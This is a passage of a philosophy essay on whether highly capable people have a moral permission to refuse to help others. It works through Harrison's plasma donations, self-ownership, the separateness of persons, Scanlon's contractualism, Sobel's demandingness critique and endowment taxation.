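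AABB's verb is probably better. Aubusson (2018), in *James Harrison*, a newspaper report of his last donation, explains that Lifeblood calculated its total from national birth data since 1964, the proportion of people who received anti-D and the risk of death from the disease. But Lifeblood also says that Australia's anti-D donors help around 45,000 mothers and their babies each year, and 54 years at that rate comes to 2.43 million. The total therefore looks like a count of everyone who had the treatment, most of whose babies would have lived without it. Aubusson writes that the disease used to kill thousands of Australian babies a year, which would make some hundreds of thousands at most over the same period. Harrison was also one of about 160 donors in the programme when he retired, although the woman who recruited him said that every ampoule ever made in Australia had some of him in it.

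The headline figure works out at about 2,000 babies saved per donation. Even if 99 per cent of that is exaggeration, each donation still saved 20. For this, Harrison put up with a needle in his right arm, where he said he didn't feel it, and looked at the ceiling because he found the sight macabre. His daughter said he was proud to have saved so many lives "without any cost or pain".

According to Lifeblood, Harrison never missed an appointment. But suppose he had decided one fortnight in 1970 that he disliked needles too much to go, and that one baby would die as a result. By Scheffler's rule he has to go, because a baby's life matters far more than ten times as much as the burden of the visit. On Nozick's view, nobody may force him to donate, even if 2,000 babies would die.

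It also wouldn't matter how Harrison got the antibody. Scientists suspect that it was connected to the 13 units of blood he received after chest surgery at the age of 14. Harrison took the transfusions as a reason to give something back, but the donors had given their blood away and couldn't have legally forced him to repay them.

### A right not to be forced and a permission not to help

It would be an outrage to strap a healthy man to a chair and drain his plasma. A man who lets a baby die because he dislikes needles also does something very wrong. Both judgements can be true, because a right not to be forced to help is different from a moral permission not to help. A man has a right not to be forced to visit his dying brother, but it may still be wrong of him to stay away.

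Cohen's definition of self-ownership distinguishes having a duty to help from being forced to help. He says nobody may press his arm into service, even when it would be morally wrong of him not to lend it. He also defends Nozick against readers who thought Nozick was recommending selfishness. Nozick objects only to forcing people to help one another, and doesn't discourage them from helping or say that those who never help are above blame.

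So self-ownership, in Cohen's sense, doesn't establish a prerogative. A prerogative is a moral permission, and Harrison could have owned his plasma and still had a duty to give it every fortnight. Similarly, the specialist's ownership of her hands settles whether anyone may force her to go to the hospital, but the dispute about prerogatives is over whether she does wrong by staying at home.

A defender could close the gap by denying that people have any duties to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a radical view, which may be libertarian, that recognises only duties such as not harming others and not interfering with them. On that view, the specialist does no wrong by staying in. But someone can believe that people own themselves without accepting this view. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* interprets Nozick's conception of rights as duties owed to the right-holder,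 and contrasts these with impersonal duties, which are owed to nobody in particular. Harrison's duty could have been impersonal. He could not know which babies his plasma would reach, so it would be natural to say that he ought to give it without saying that he owed it to any of them.

Cohen found another possible argument in Nozick's comparison with slavery. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, a libertarian reply to Cohen, sets out Cohen's reconstruction. If someone has an obligation to serve another person and never agreed to it, that person has the kind of right over his labour that a slave-owner has, and he is to that extent a slave. Nobody should be a slave to any extent, so nobody should have obligations of this kind. If the argument worked, everyone, however capable, would be fully permitted not to help strangers.

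Cohen denies the first step. A man may have an obligation to his ailing mother that he never agreed to, and this doesn't give her a slave-owner's rights over him. One could object that this is the wrong sort of example because nobody may enforce the son's obligation. But anyone who objects this way has already accepted Cohen's point that people can have duties to help without being anyone's slaves.

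Cohen also doubts that every trace of slavery is intolerable. Locking up an innocent person for a short time is very different from locking him up for life, and he thinks a limited amount of forced labour is likewise very different from a lifetime of it. Libertarians reply that redistributive taxation is more like locking up the same innocent man briefly, again and again, for as long as he lives. This is a fair objection to 1,173 compulsory visits to a donor centre, but a much weaker one to a single visit during a shortage.

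It could therefore be wrong to refuse to make one donation. Self-ownership gives no reason to deny this, and the burden is so small that almost any duty to aid others would require the donation. Whether the authorities could take it by force depends on how strict the right is, and Nozick offers little help with that. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights*, complains that readers would expect a theory of rights from him, or at least a clear picture of why redistributive taxes violate them, but get neither.

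### Phone calls, sparks and catastrophes

Suppose a defender does add the premise that nobody has a duty to help. If a nurse rings a specialist at home to ask which of two drugs will save a patient, the specialist may hang up, even if she knows the answer and wouldn't mind giving it in one word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view never requires people to benefit others, even when they could do so without any sacrifice. Scheffler's rule would require the specialist to answer.

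This verdict has the same source as the protection that capable people enjoy, which is that ownership doesn't depend on how much others need something or how little the owner needs it. A woman owns each hair on her head as completely as she owns her heart. The philosopher David Sobel has objected on these grounds that libertarians treat trivial and grave intrusions alike.

Some defenders of self-ownership admit the difficulty. In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka imagine someone putting out a dangerous fire who accidentally sends a chip of stone flying a hundred yards, where it flicks a bystander's hand. Under strict self-ownership, the firefighter has violated the bystander's rights. They expect most people with libertarian inclinations to reject that conclusion, and they describe a looser version of full self-ownership.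 It matches the strict version except perhaps when any one of four conditions holds: the chance of an intrusion is very small, the harm would be trivial, nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or the benefit to others is enormous, as in preventing a social catastrophe.

The looser version's exception for enormous benefits can weaken protection for the people able to provide them. This version protects an ordinary man's kidney, because taking it would foreseeably do him serious harm and would avert no catastrophe. His kidney would be less secure if it held the only cure for a plague. Vallentyne and colleagues don't say that anyone may take it in that case, but their looser thesis doesn't rule this out, as it does for organs that are merely useful. Harrison's plasma is even less secure, because a needle prick would also do him only trivial harm. Only strict self-ownership protects the most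 capable exactly as it protects everyone else, and even sympathetic philosophers find that version hard to accept.

### Woollard's weaker claim

Fiona Woollard's argument also relies on what belongs to a person, but it concerns moral permission from the start. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, our bodies, time and resources must truly belong to us, or be under our authority. If we had to give them up whenever others would gain slightly more than we lost, they would be no more ours than anyone else's, so we need some permission to keep them. This argument requires only that people have a special say over their own lives, not that they have the slaveholder's complete set of rights.

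The argument is compatible with some very strong claims by others. It rules out having to give up what is yours because someone else would benefit slightly more from it, but the babies Harrison helped stood to gain vastly more than he would lose. A house still belongs to its owner even if a lost walker may break a window to get out of a blizzard. Likewise, Harrison's arm would still have been his own even if he had been obliged to offer it when lives depended on it.

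Woollard herself accepts a duty to rescue someone in immediate danger, which she thinks is separate from the general duty to do good, and stronger. The usual example is Singer's drowning child, who is close by, visible and without any other rescuer. The babies who needed anti-D were scattered across Australia and nobody could yet identify them, so in those respects donating plasma is more like giving to charity. But very few people could take Harrison's place. If rescue is so urgent partly because nobody else can help, then an act that would be charity for anyone else will often be closer to a rescue for someone with a rare ability.

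Woollard's reasoning is more useful when the demands are repeated. Suppose the house stands on a mountain pass where walkers get lost every night, and its owner must always let them in. On any one night she is helping in an emergency, but after a year she is running a public shelter. The specialist is in the same position under Scheffler's rule. A single evening at the hospital leaves her time her own, but if she has to go every evening, it is hard to see how her evenings still belong to her.

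This argument supports a limit on total sacrifice, at least of time, that wouldn't change with capability. A person with no time of her own has lost authority over her life whether strangers would gain 40 units from each of her evenings or 4,000. The argument doesn't specify how much time she must have left, and a critic could reasonably propose one evening a week.

A total limit would not have excused Harrison. Even at two hours a visit, his 1,173 donations would have taken less than a hundred days of his 88-year life. He could have had a duty to make every donation and still have had nearly all his time to himself.

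### Talents and fortunes

Harrison's power to help came from his blood, the specialist's comes from her hands and training, and a billionaire's comes mostly from land, shares and bank accounts. Nozick protects all three, because he thinks self-owners can acquire equally strong rights over unequal shares of the external world. In his view, taking someone's legitimately acquired property may be less outrageous than taking his arm, but it is wrong for much the same reason.

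Cohen thinks owning oneself is different from owning natural resources. The fact that an arm is mine is at least some reason to think I should decide what it does. Nobody has that kind of tie to a coalfield, and it is plausible that no one has a better claim than anyone else to one that nobody has worked on. A person can therefore accept self-ownership and still question who owns the world's resources.

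Left-libertarians answer that people fully own themselves, but that land, seas, air and minerals in their natural state belong to everyone in some egalitarian sense. In one version of this view, anyone who claims a natural resource must pay the other members of society their per-person share of what the claim would fetch in a competitive market. In another, people may take only as much as leaves everyone an equally valuable opportunity for a good life.

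This view treats equally capable people differently depending on where their capability came from. An heir to an oilfield and a surgeon who has saved up her fees might each be able to give away a hundred million dollars. The heir may owe a large part of his fortune to everyone else, and he can't refuse to pay by appealing to self-ownership. The surgeon would owe much less because she has used up far less of the natural world. A finance minister is worse placed than either of them, because her power over the budget was never hers. She may go home in the evening, but she isn't free to leave the treasury idle.

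Self-ownership may protect a surgeon's control over her work more securely than her income from it. Taylor (2005), in *Self-Ownership and the Limits of Libertarianism*, separates the right to control one's body and labour from a right to the income they bring in. The right of control rules out conscription, compulsory jury service and "Good Samaritan" laws, which force bystanders to help. The right to income has a different basis. In Taylor's example, Andy sells an hour of labour to Betty for ten dollars, and a warlord steals two of them as she hands over the money. The warlord has interfered with Betty's power to pay, but Andy has still sold the hour he meant to sell. If that is right, a state can take part of what the surgeon's patients pay without claiming any control over whether she operates.

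Cohen came to doubt that self-ownership and equality could be combined. If everyone started with an equal share of the world's resources and owned their own talents, the talented and the lucky would soon have more than everyone else. The alternative is for everyone to own the world jointly, so that each person can veto any use of it. Cohen imagines two joint owners, Able, who can produce food and other goods, and Infirm, who can produce nothing. Able can't plant a seed without Infirm's consent, so his greater talent need not earn him a greater share. But since he can't do anything else without that consent either, it is hard to see what he gains from owning himself.

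Cohen replied that a worker with no property, who must find an employer or starve, is no better off than Able, who needs a joint owner's permission, although Nozick regards the worker as a full self-owner. He concludes that Nozick and the egalitarian both have trouble accommodating real freedom. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* answers that the comparison holds only in a world of two people, because each extra employer gives the worker another option, whereas each extra joint owner is another person whose permission Able needs. This is a good answer about workers, but a prerogative is meant to secure the chance to use one's talents on one's own projects, and someone can own her talents completely and still lack that chance.

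In *Left-Libertarianism*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried (2004) doubts that calling people owners settles very much. She points out that lawyers have long treated ownership as a bundle of separate rights. The owner of an estate can let one person live on it, another farm it and a third mine it, and still be its owner in name. The state can tax the land and forbid the owner to use it in ways that harm the neighbours. Any right the owner does have comes at the neighbours' expense, since a right to run a meat-rendering plant is also a right to make them put up with the smell. If Fried is correct, the specialist's owning herself doesn't settle whether she may refuse to work in an epidemic. Someone has to argue that her bundle includes that right, and to do so they will have to weigh her interests against her patients'.

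Vallentyne and colleagues reply that full ownership means the strongest set of rights a person can have over one thing while others have the same rights over everything else. A man who owns a hammer may swing it, but not at someone else's car. Likewise, nobody may use another person's body without permission. This is a reasonable answer about bodies, but they defer the question of why we should think people own themselves so fully.

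Fried also argues that left-libertarians define fair shares so generously that their view risks becoming ordinary egalitarianism. Vallentyne and colleagues accept the egalitarian label, but one of them, Hillel Steiner, goes further by counting inherited genetic information as a natural resource in which everyone has a share. A surgeon born with steady hands might then owe other people something for them, which comes close to a tax on what she could earn. Harrison, whose antibodies probably came from a transfusion, would owe nothing for them on this basis.

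## Does the separateness of persons set a limit that capability cannot move?

Self-ownership protects the specialist by ruling out any comparison between her interests and her patients'. A defender of prerogatives who finds that too blunt can accept the comparison but object to adding the patients' gains together. The 4,000 units that count against her evening at home may be a total that no single patient receives. This objection rests on the separateness of persons, the claim that a larger gain to one person doesn't by itself compensate for another person's loss.

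### An objection to adding people together

John Rawls gave the idea its best-known statement in section 5 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A sensible person may accept a miserable year of training in return for a better decade afterwards, because the same person lives through both. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were stages in one long life. Lazar (2019) summarises the point in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*: it is wrong to apply to a group the decision procedure that suits an individual choosing for himself.

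Nozick makes a similar argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In a guide to his thought, Essential Scholars (2022) give the example of someone who skips a party to study for an important exam. She misses the party, but she also gets the exam result. Nozick points out that a society consists only of different people with their own lives, so when it makes one member lose out for the sake of others, no larger being bears the loss and receives the gain. Using one person to benefit the rest ignores the fact that his is "the only life he has".

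In the essay "Equality" (1979), Thomas Nagel proposed comparing people's claims in pairs instead of adding them up, and choosing the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person with the most reason to object to it.

Nozick used the separateness of persons to limit what a state may do to its citizens. Rawls used it to support a society arranged around its worst-off members, and Nagel's comparisons favour whoever has the most urgent need, so both ended up asking more of fortunate people. None of the three was trying to excuse people from helping strangers.

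A utilitarian may protest that she does care about people separately. Richard Yetter Chappell, whose argument Lazar discusses, takes the charge to be that utilitarians treat people like banknotes, where someone who loses a ten-pound note and gains two fives has lost nothing. He answers that utilitarians can mourn the person who lost out and still judge the loss worthwhile. Lazar replies that this doesn't meet the objection, which is that people may not trade some human lives for others, however much they regret it. By contrast, a ranger may cull some kangaroos to save the rest from starvation, though he ought to feel bad about it.

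### From a ban on adding to a permission

A defender of prerogatives has to establish at least two more claims. The first is a constraint that nobody may impose a loss on a retired surgeon merely because others would gain more. The second is a permission for her not to impose that loss on herself. Someone could accept the constraint without the permission, holding that nobody may force her out of retirement but that she ought to return voluntarily.

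Lazar thinks this position is inconsistent. If morality required her to bear the cost, others could usually make her bear it, for example by taxing her, so anyone who rejects the permission also undermines the constraint. He allows exceptions where force would defeat its own purpose, as with a father's duty to love his children. But there may be other exceptions, such as the duty to visit a dying brother, which nobody may enforce even if a forced visit would comfort him.

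In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the argument from moral status, Frances Kamm (2007) and Lazar hold that if people always had to do whatever promoted the most good, they would matter only as means to it. Lazar compares such a person to a cell in a spreadsheet, which matters only for what it adds to the total. In his view people's well-being matters, but people also matter unconditionally, so their importance never depends entirely on how much well-being they stand to gain or lose. If a surgeon had to give up X units of well-being whenever someone else would gain X + 1, her importance would depend entirely on those amounts. So she must have some permission to refuse, and others must be under some constraint against taking the X units from her.

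This argument applies to capable people as much as to anyone else, but it establishes little about how far the permission extends. It rules out requiring people to make sacrifices for only slightly larger gains to others, and a weight much lower than ten would be enough for that. Lazar himself concludes that people must accept a fairly small burden when doing so would help others much more, because others matter too.

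In a related objection to Kamm, Kagan had argued that it is a privilege to be someone whom others may not sacrifice, but also a privilege to be someone for whom others must make sacrifices, and that it isn't obvious which is worth more. Lazar answers that people can have both. They can, but the more the surgeon must sacrifice for each patient, the less protection the surgeon has against being sacrificed.

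### The surgeon who wants to retire

Suppose a surgeon wants to retire and would lose 400 units by working for one more year. She would spend the year perfecting an operation that nobody else could perfect. In one version of the case, the operation would save one patient, who would gain 4,000 units. In another, it would save a thousand patients, who would gain 4,000 units each. The surgeon's work and sacrifice are the same in both.

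With one patient, the shortfall from retiring is 3,600, which is less than ten times her sacrifice, so she may retire under Scheffler's rule. With a thousand patients, the gain to others is 4,000,000 and the shortfall is 3,999,600, so she must stay. For the rule to still permit her to retire, the weight on her sacrifice would have to be 9,999 instead of ten.

But nobody suffers a loss of 4,000,000 units. Each patient loses only his own life, and his death is no worse for him because 999 others die too. If each patient has to put his own claim to the surgeon, without adding anyone else's, the strongest claim she faces is 4,000 units against her 400, whether there is one patient or a thousand. So if she may retire when one patient needs her, she may also retire when a thousand do.

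This way of comparing claims is closely associated with the contractualism of T. M. Scanlon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists look for principles that no one can reasonably reject, rather than principles that everyone would accept. On Scanlon's version, people may reject a principle only because of what it would mean for their own lives, and they must take other people's reasons into account. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) returns to his earlier example of a technician in pain in a television station's transmitter room during a match. The station can help him only by interrupting the broadcast. If we added up the viewers' pleasure, a large enough audience would outweigh his pain, but no individual viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

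One-by-one comparison is the best support for a prerogative that doesn't shrink. Scheffler's argument gives the surgeon the same weight as anyone else, but her range of permitted choices still narrows as the number of patients rises. One-by-one comparison can give her the same weight and also keep that range steady. It explains why the number of patients shouldn't matter, without requiring that she live for retirement or own her hands.

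However, it works only when people become more capable by helping more people, not by helping each person more. If the specialist's 4,000 units consist of 40 units for each of a hundred patients, each patient's claim, compared one by one, is no stronger than the claim faced by the woman whose help was worth 40, so the specialist may stay at home too. If a single patient gets all 4,000, the specialist must go, as before.

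The separateness of persons also doesn't supply the extra weight that a prerogative gives to the agent's own interests. A life is worth more than a year of retirement, so if the surgeon's loss counted only at its actual size, she would have to postpone retirement to save one patient just as she would to save a thousand. Her prerogative would not shrink as the number of patients she could save grew, but it would permit her almost nothing.

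### Do the numbers count after all?

Refusing to add people's claims together makes it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five people rather than one. Suppose one stranger is stranded on a rock with the tide rising, five are stranded on another, and a boatman can reach only one rock. Compared one by one, each of the five has a claim exactly as strong as the lone stranger's, so none of them could object if the boatman saved the one. Scanlon once tried to avoid this result by arguing that a member of the larger group could complain that her presence made no difference. Michael Otsuka pointed out that this complaint gives no individual a sufficient personal reason to reject a principle that lets the boatman save the one.

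Scanlon now thinks it was a mistake to compare each claim with only the strongest claim on the other side, because contractualists are supposed to take everyone's reasons into account. On his revised view, equally strong reasons counterbalance one another. The lone stranger's reason to want rescue counterbalances that of one of the five, so nothing opposes the reasons of the other four. People must still object on their own behalf, but an objection is harder to sustain the more others would lose by it. He also now explains the transmitter case by arguing that the technician's pain releases the station from its obligation to provide an uninterrupted match, so the viewers have no claims of that kind to add up.

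This revision weakens the surgeon's position. If she objects to a principle that would make her work another year, she must answer the reasons of a thousand patients instead of one. Scanlon's argument covers only cases where everyone would lose the same thing, and he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones. But here the surgeon has the lesser burden, so it would be surprising if the extra patients made no difference.

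Lazar gives a reason to doubt that a defender can accept that numbers matter in choices between strangers but deny that they count against the person who has to make the sacrifice. Most believers in constraints think it can be permissible to kill one person to save a large enough number of others. If so, he argues, some number of lives must also be enough to require a person to give up her own, and a smaller number enough to require something less, such as a year of retirement. Someone who thinks killing is never permissible can resist this argument. Anyone else should expect the surgeon to lose her permission at some point as the number of patients rises.

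### One patient after another

Patients' claims also recur, like the demands on the specialist's evenings. Suppose the surgeon could save one patient each day, losing 2 units herself each time. The shortfall from refusing would be 3,998, which exceeds her limit of 20, so she must operate every day. After 200 days she has lost 400 units without being free to refuse on any of them. That is as much as she would have lost from the year's work, which she was free to refuse when it would have saved only one patient.

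Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argues that in the world as it is now, contractualist duties to help people in need are not significantly less demanding than utilitarian ones. As in her work on integrity, she thinks a plausible utilitarianism would demand considerably less in a better world, but she argues that contractualism would remain extremely demanding in any world people could realistically bring about.

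Comparing losses one by one can demand more of helpers than adding them up. Suppose that saving one last person would take a small sacrifice from each of a million helpers. A utilitarian could add up the helpers' losses and conclude that the rescue wasn't worth it. A contractualist who refuses to add losses compares the person's life with each helper's small loss, and so concludes that every helper has to contribute.

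Scanlon grants that contractualism tends towards very demanding requirements. One way to limit them is to add up the surgeon's own losses. The separateness of persons is an objection to adding losses across different lives, but all her working days belong to one life. Scanlon judges general principles instead of single acts, so he counts everything a person would lose by following a principle. His example is a person who often has to walk past a pond where children play unsupervised.

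If we add up the surgeon's losses but not the patients' claims, then with a weight of ten she may stop after 182 operations, when she has lost 364 units. A more capable surgeon who could treat two patients a day with the same daily loss may also stop after 182 days. She would have given up the same amount but saved 364 people instead of 182.

This result is attractive to a defender because greater capability no longer increases the total sacrifice. But the 183rd patient would die for lack of a day's work that would be a sacrifice of 2 units for the surgeon. Any ceiling on lifetime sacrifice faces the same difficulty. Scanlon says only that accumulated burdens may or may not be enough to excuse someone.

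Scanlon relies more heavily on people's reasons to want security. Parfit had imagined that Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many. Parfit thought Scanlon's theory implied that Grey must give up the organ, because White has more to lose. Scanlon answers that White would need a general right to demand organs from others, and that anyone could end up either making such a demand or having to meet one. White could keep his new organ only until someone came along who would benefit from it more. Scanlon therefore thinks the right would be worth too little to justify giving up secure possession of one's own organs, though he allows that others may disagree. He accepts a duty to pull people out of ponds because it doesn't undermine itself in this way.

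This reply helps very capable people less. It assumes that each person could be either a helper or a recipient, but most people can be fairly sure they will never be the only surgeon able to save a thousand lives. Almost everyone else would lose nothing under a principle that made such a surgeon postpone her retirement by a year, and it might save their lives. The surgeon can still object on her own behalf, but she can't argue, as Grey can, that the people making the demand would lose the same security.

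### The patients' complaint

Sobel (2007), in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, asks why we worry about the helper's losses. Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die unless he gives her one. Critics of consequentialism complain that it asks too much of Joe. But if morality lets him keep both kidneys, Sally dies, and if we measure only what each would lose, she has the stronger complaint. Sobel quotes Nagel's observation that possible winners and losers are in symmetrical positions if we measure sacrifice against the alternatives instead of the status quo.

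Sobel concludes that critics who call only Joe's loss a "demand" already assume that the losses a morality requires people to bear matter more than the losses it allows them to suffer. He sees this as the distinction between causing and allowing harm, applied to moral theories instead of people. Anyone who accepts this distinction has already rejected consequentialism, so the complaint that consequentialism demands too much can't be the fundamental reason for rejecting it.

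The separateness of persons doesn't defeat Sobel's argument, because the people left unhelped are separate persons too. Each of the surgeon's thousand patients would lose ten times as much as she would. Sobel considers comparing losses one person at a time and finds that this favours Sally. It would favour the helper if she could prevent millions of headaches only by giving up her life. He thinks that treating such cases differently requires a reason other than demandingness, and the separateness of persons is one. But it would not help the surgeon, whose patients each have much more at stake than a headache.

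The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes Sobel's diagnosis. A duty not to kill can be demanding because it makes a person allow her own death, so demandingness doesn't always depend on the distinction between causing and allowing. On this account, how demanding a duty is depends only on its effects on the person it applies to. This is a reasonable account of what people mean by "demanding", but Sobel anticipated this kind of reply. He argues that if only the helper's losses count as demands, people could still lose less overall under a more demanding morality, and we would need some further reason to care that it was demanding.

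Liam Murphy also rejects the complaint about demands, but he defends leaving out what a morality merely permits. We don't credit a morality with kindnesses it leaves optional, so he thinks we shouldn't count the losses it leaves optional against it. Sobel asks us to imagine ordinary morality changed only so that anyone may do whatever they like to Joe. Joe would have good reason to complain, even though nobody has to hurt him. People tend to look after themselves, so they will predictably use such permissions at others' expense.

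Another possible difference is that Joe would have to impose his loss on himself, and Sally wouldn't. Brian McElwee argues on this basis that few people could motivate themselves to follow a morality that required large sacrifices. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* responds that people's motivation depends partly on their upbringing, their institutions and what they already believe they owe. If surgeons commonly worked an extra year when lives depended on it, doing so might not seem much to ask.

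A critic could also refuse to justify the distinction between requiring and permitting a loss any further, on the grounds that it is credible in itself and every justification has to stop somewhere. Tedesco (2011) considers this reply in *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*. He rejects it because of brain-imaging studies in which people considered ways to save five people from a runaway trolley. Thinking about pushing a man off a footbridge engaged brain areas concerned with emotion more than thinking about flicking a switch did, and Tedesco infers that moral intuitions may be little more than evolutionary residue. But those studies were about killing, not about refusing to help, and a judgement with an emotional cause can still be correct.

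The best reply to Sobel accepts most of what he says. He argues only that complaints about the size of a loss can't establish the distinction between losses morality requires and losses it permits, not that the distinction is mistaken. A defender can base the distinction on something else, as Lazar does when he derives both Joe's permission to keep his kidney and the constraint against taking it from the idea that people matter unconditionally. This explains why Joe's case rests on more than the size of his loss. But Sally matters unconditionally too, and Lazar's argument doesn't settle whether giving up a kidney is a reasonable sacrifice to save her life, or giving up a year of retirement to save a patient's.

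## Does a cap on impact treat capable people unfairly?

Someone who has to give up a kidney, or a year of retirement, can complain about the size of the loss. A person under an impact cap can also complain that other people are still allowed to do what she is not.

Suppose Ada heats her house with a cheap, smoky fuel. She gains 2 units of well-being from it, and her neighbours lose 10 from the smoke. Ben, who is a hundred times more capable, owns a factory. He gains 200 by burning the same fuel there, and the people living around it lose 1,000. In each case others lose five times what the owner gains. Scheffler's rule with a weight of ten permits both choices, because Ada's shortfall of 8 is under her limit of 20 and Ben's shortfall of 800 is under his limit of 2,000. An impact cap of 500 stops only Ben, who has to give up his 200 units while Ada keeps her 2.

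Ben can add that a hundred households like Ada's would together gain 200 and impose a loss of 1,000 on their neighbours, just as his factory does, and that the cap would let all of them continue.

A critic might reply that the hundred households should stop too, because small effects add up, as Parfit argued about commuters who each cause small delays. But this objection is that the cap is too lenient to Ada, and a cap low enough to catch her 10 units would leave everyone little room to act. The fairness of a cap that binds only some people depends largely on whether it limits the harm they do or the good they leave undone.

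### Fifty minutes a day

Under a cap on harm, Ben must burn cleaner fuel or close the factory, and he could comply by not working. Under a cap on good left undone, he could exceed the limit by resting. If an hour of his work is worth 600 to others, every hour of rest leaves 600 of good undone, which breaks a cap of 500.

If the cap applied to each choice separately, Ben could evade it by resting for fifty minutes, working for one minute, and then resting for another fifty. So an effective cap would have to cover a period of time. If it covers a day, Ben has fifty minutes to himself. He may also eat and sleep, but only because he would do less good if he collapsed. An hour of Ada's work is worth 6 to others, so she could do nothing for all sixteen of her waking hours, every day of her life, and others would lose only 96 a day, which is well below the cap.

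Under Scheffler's rule, Ben could keep any hour worth about 55 units or more to him. That is a high threshold, but his daughter's wedding might meet it. A cap does not depend on what he would sacrifice, so under it he could attend only the first fifty minutes.

This looks like conscription, even though the cap is a moral requirement that nobody has to enforce. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have argued for decades about a very similar proposal to tax people on their talents.

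### Taxing what people could earn

An endowment tax is based on what a person could earn, not on what they do earn. Zelenak (2006), in *Taxing Endowment*, quotes an early supporter, Francis Walker, the first president of the American Economic Association. Walker argued in 1888 that this was the only theoretically just tax, because an income tax rewards people for being idle and wasting their abilities. Nearly a century later, the economist David Bradford compared a professional quarterback who works only one afternoon a week to a man with no valuable skills who earns more by working very hard at a menial job. Bradford thought the quarterback should ideally pay more tax, because he could have taken the menial job and also had a better opportunity.

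Egalitarians have their own reason to like a tax on talent. Many of them hold that a just society would even out differences that come from luck and leave alone those that come from choice. Talent is largely luck, and how much to work is a choice, so a tax on talent seems to even out the right differences.

Most egalitarians still reject a tax on potential earnings. Rawls objected that it would force people with greater abilities into occupations that paid enough to cover it, interfering with their liberty to conduct their own lives. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, called this danger the "slavery of the talented". In Zelenak's illustration, a man could earn $10 million a year by using one rare skill full time, and his next best job would pay $100,000. A 20 per cent tax on his potential earnings would be $2 million. He would have to do the $10 million job all year, even if he hated it,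 because no other job would pay enough to cover the tax.

The tax doesn't have to be high to have this effect. Sugin (2010), in *A Philosophical Objection to the Optimal Tax Model*, compares an investment banker on $1 million a year with an equally able disaster-relief worker on $40,000. A 3 per cent tax on what each could earn is $30,000, which the banker will hardly notice but which leaves the relief worker with $10,000 to live on. At 5 per cent she owes $50,000, which is more than her salary, so she has to find other work.

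Sugin's example also shows a difference between an endowment tax and an impact cap. The tax measures capability by what the market would pay, but the relief worker may already be doing more good than the banker. A cap on how much good a person may leave undone would probably let her continue in relief work, and might require the banker to do it too.

### Can liberals object and still tax wages?

Rawls and Dworkin accepted redistributive taxes on what people actually earn. Nozick said such taxes were on a par with forced labour. In *Enslaving the Beachcomber*, Stark (2005) asks how liberals can reject Nozick's complaint but make a similar one about an endowment tax.

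Zelenak describes a case that Stark adapted from Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel. A sculptor and a corporate lawyer could each earn $500,000 a year by practising law. The sculptor wants to spend all his time on pieces he will never sell, and the lawyer wants to earn enough to buy a $500,000 painting. Under a 20 per cent endowment tax, the sculptor has to practise law for a fifth of his time to raise $100,000. Under a 20 per cent income tax, the lawyer has to settle for a $400,000 painting. Each loses a fifth of what he wanted, and Stark sees no difference in kind or degree between the two losses of liberty. He concludes that liberals must either accept the endowment tax as an ideal or join Nozick in rejecting taxes on wages. They could avoid this choice only by holding that sculpting is a worthier way to live than earning and spending, and liberals usually want the state to stay neutral on such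 questions.

Murphy and Nagel had used nearly the same case to reach the opposite conclusion. In their version, the tax leaves a lawyer who would like to sculpt with almost no time for it. Zelenak traces the disagreement to different assumptions about whether lawyers can work part time. Stark supposes that someone can practise corporate law one day a week at the full hourly rate. Murphy and Nagel suppose that firms want lawyers full time or not at all, so the sculptor must work all year to pay a tax of a fifth of his potential salary. Zelenak thinks a few people are in the position Stark imagines, and suggests that Tom Cruise could pay his tax by spending ten weeks a year on a film. But he thinks most highly paid professionals are not in that position.

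The cap is a worse problem for Ben than inflexible employers, because even if he could work whatever hours he liked, a cap of 500 a day would leave him very little of his time. In sixteen waking hours he could do 9,600 units of good, and he may leave only 500 undone, so he has to deliver 9,100. That is an endowment tax of about 95 per cent, made up of a small allowance and a rate of 100 per cent on everything above it. Stark's argument is persuasive partly because the sculptor keeps four days out of five, and Zelenak remarks that even a rate of 50 per cent would be much more troubling. So one can accept everything Stark says about modest taxes and still think that Ben has a grievance.

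The legal scholar Daniel Markovits offers a way to decide how high a rate should be. In Zelenak's account, he imagines people who know their own skills and the range of wages in their society, but not which wage their skills will bring. They can buy insurance against a low wage, and those who turn out to be well paid will fund it through their premiums. Markovits argues that nobody would buy enough insurance to bring everyone up to the average. The premiums would take everything that better-paid people earned above the average, so each of them would have to work as hard as possible at the best-paid job available. Using American wages from 1999, he estimates that people would insure themselves only up to a level more than 25 per cent below the average.

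In *Endowment Taxation and Equality of Resources*, Sam replies that this result depends on doubtful factual assumptions, and that in other plausible circumstances people might agree to rates that would enslave the talented. Ben's case supports the reply. Markovits's gamblers are cautious because many people would lose their freedom, namely everyone with an above-average wage. If only one person in a million were like Ben, a self-interested gambler might well vote for the cap, enjoy the benefits of his work and accept the tiny risk of being him. So the insurance argument protects moderately talented people better than exceptional ones.

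The economist James Mirrlees worked out the effects of a purely utilitarian endowment tax, assuming that officials could observe everyone's potential wage and that people were otherwise alike. Everyone would have the same amount of money to spend, but the ablest would work the longest hours, because an hour of their time produces the most. The most talented people would therefore be the worst off, because they would have the least leisure. Zelenak expects this result to turn some supporters away from utilitarianism.

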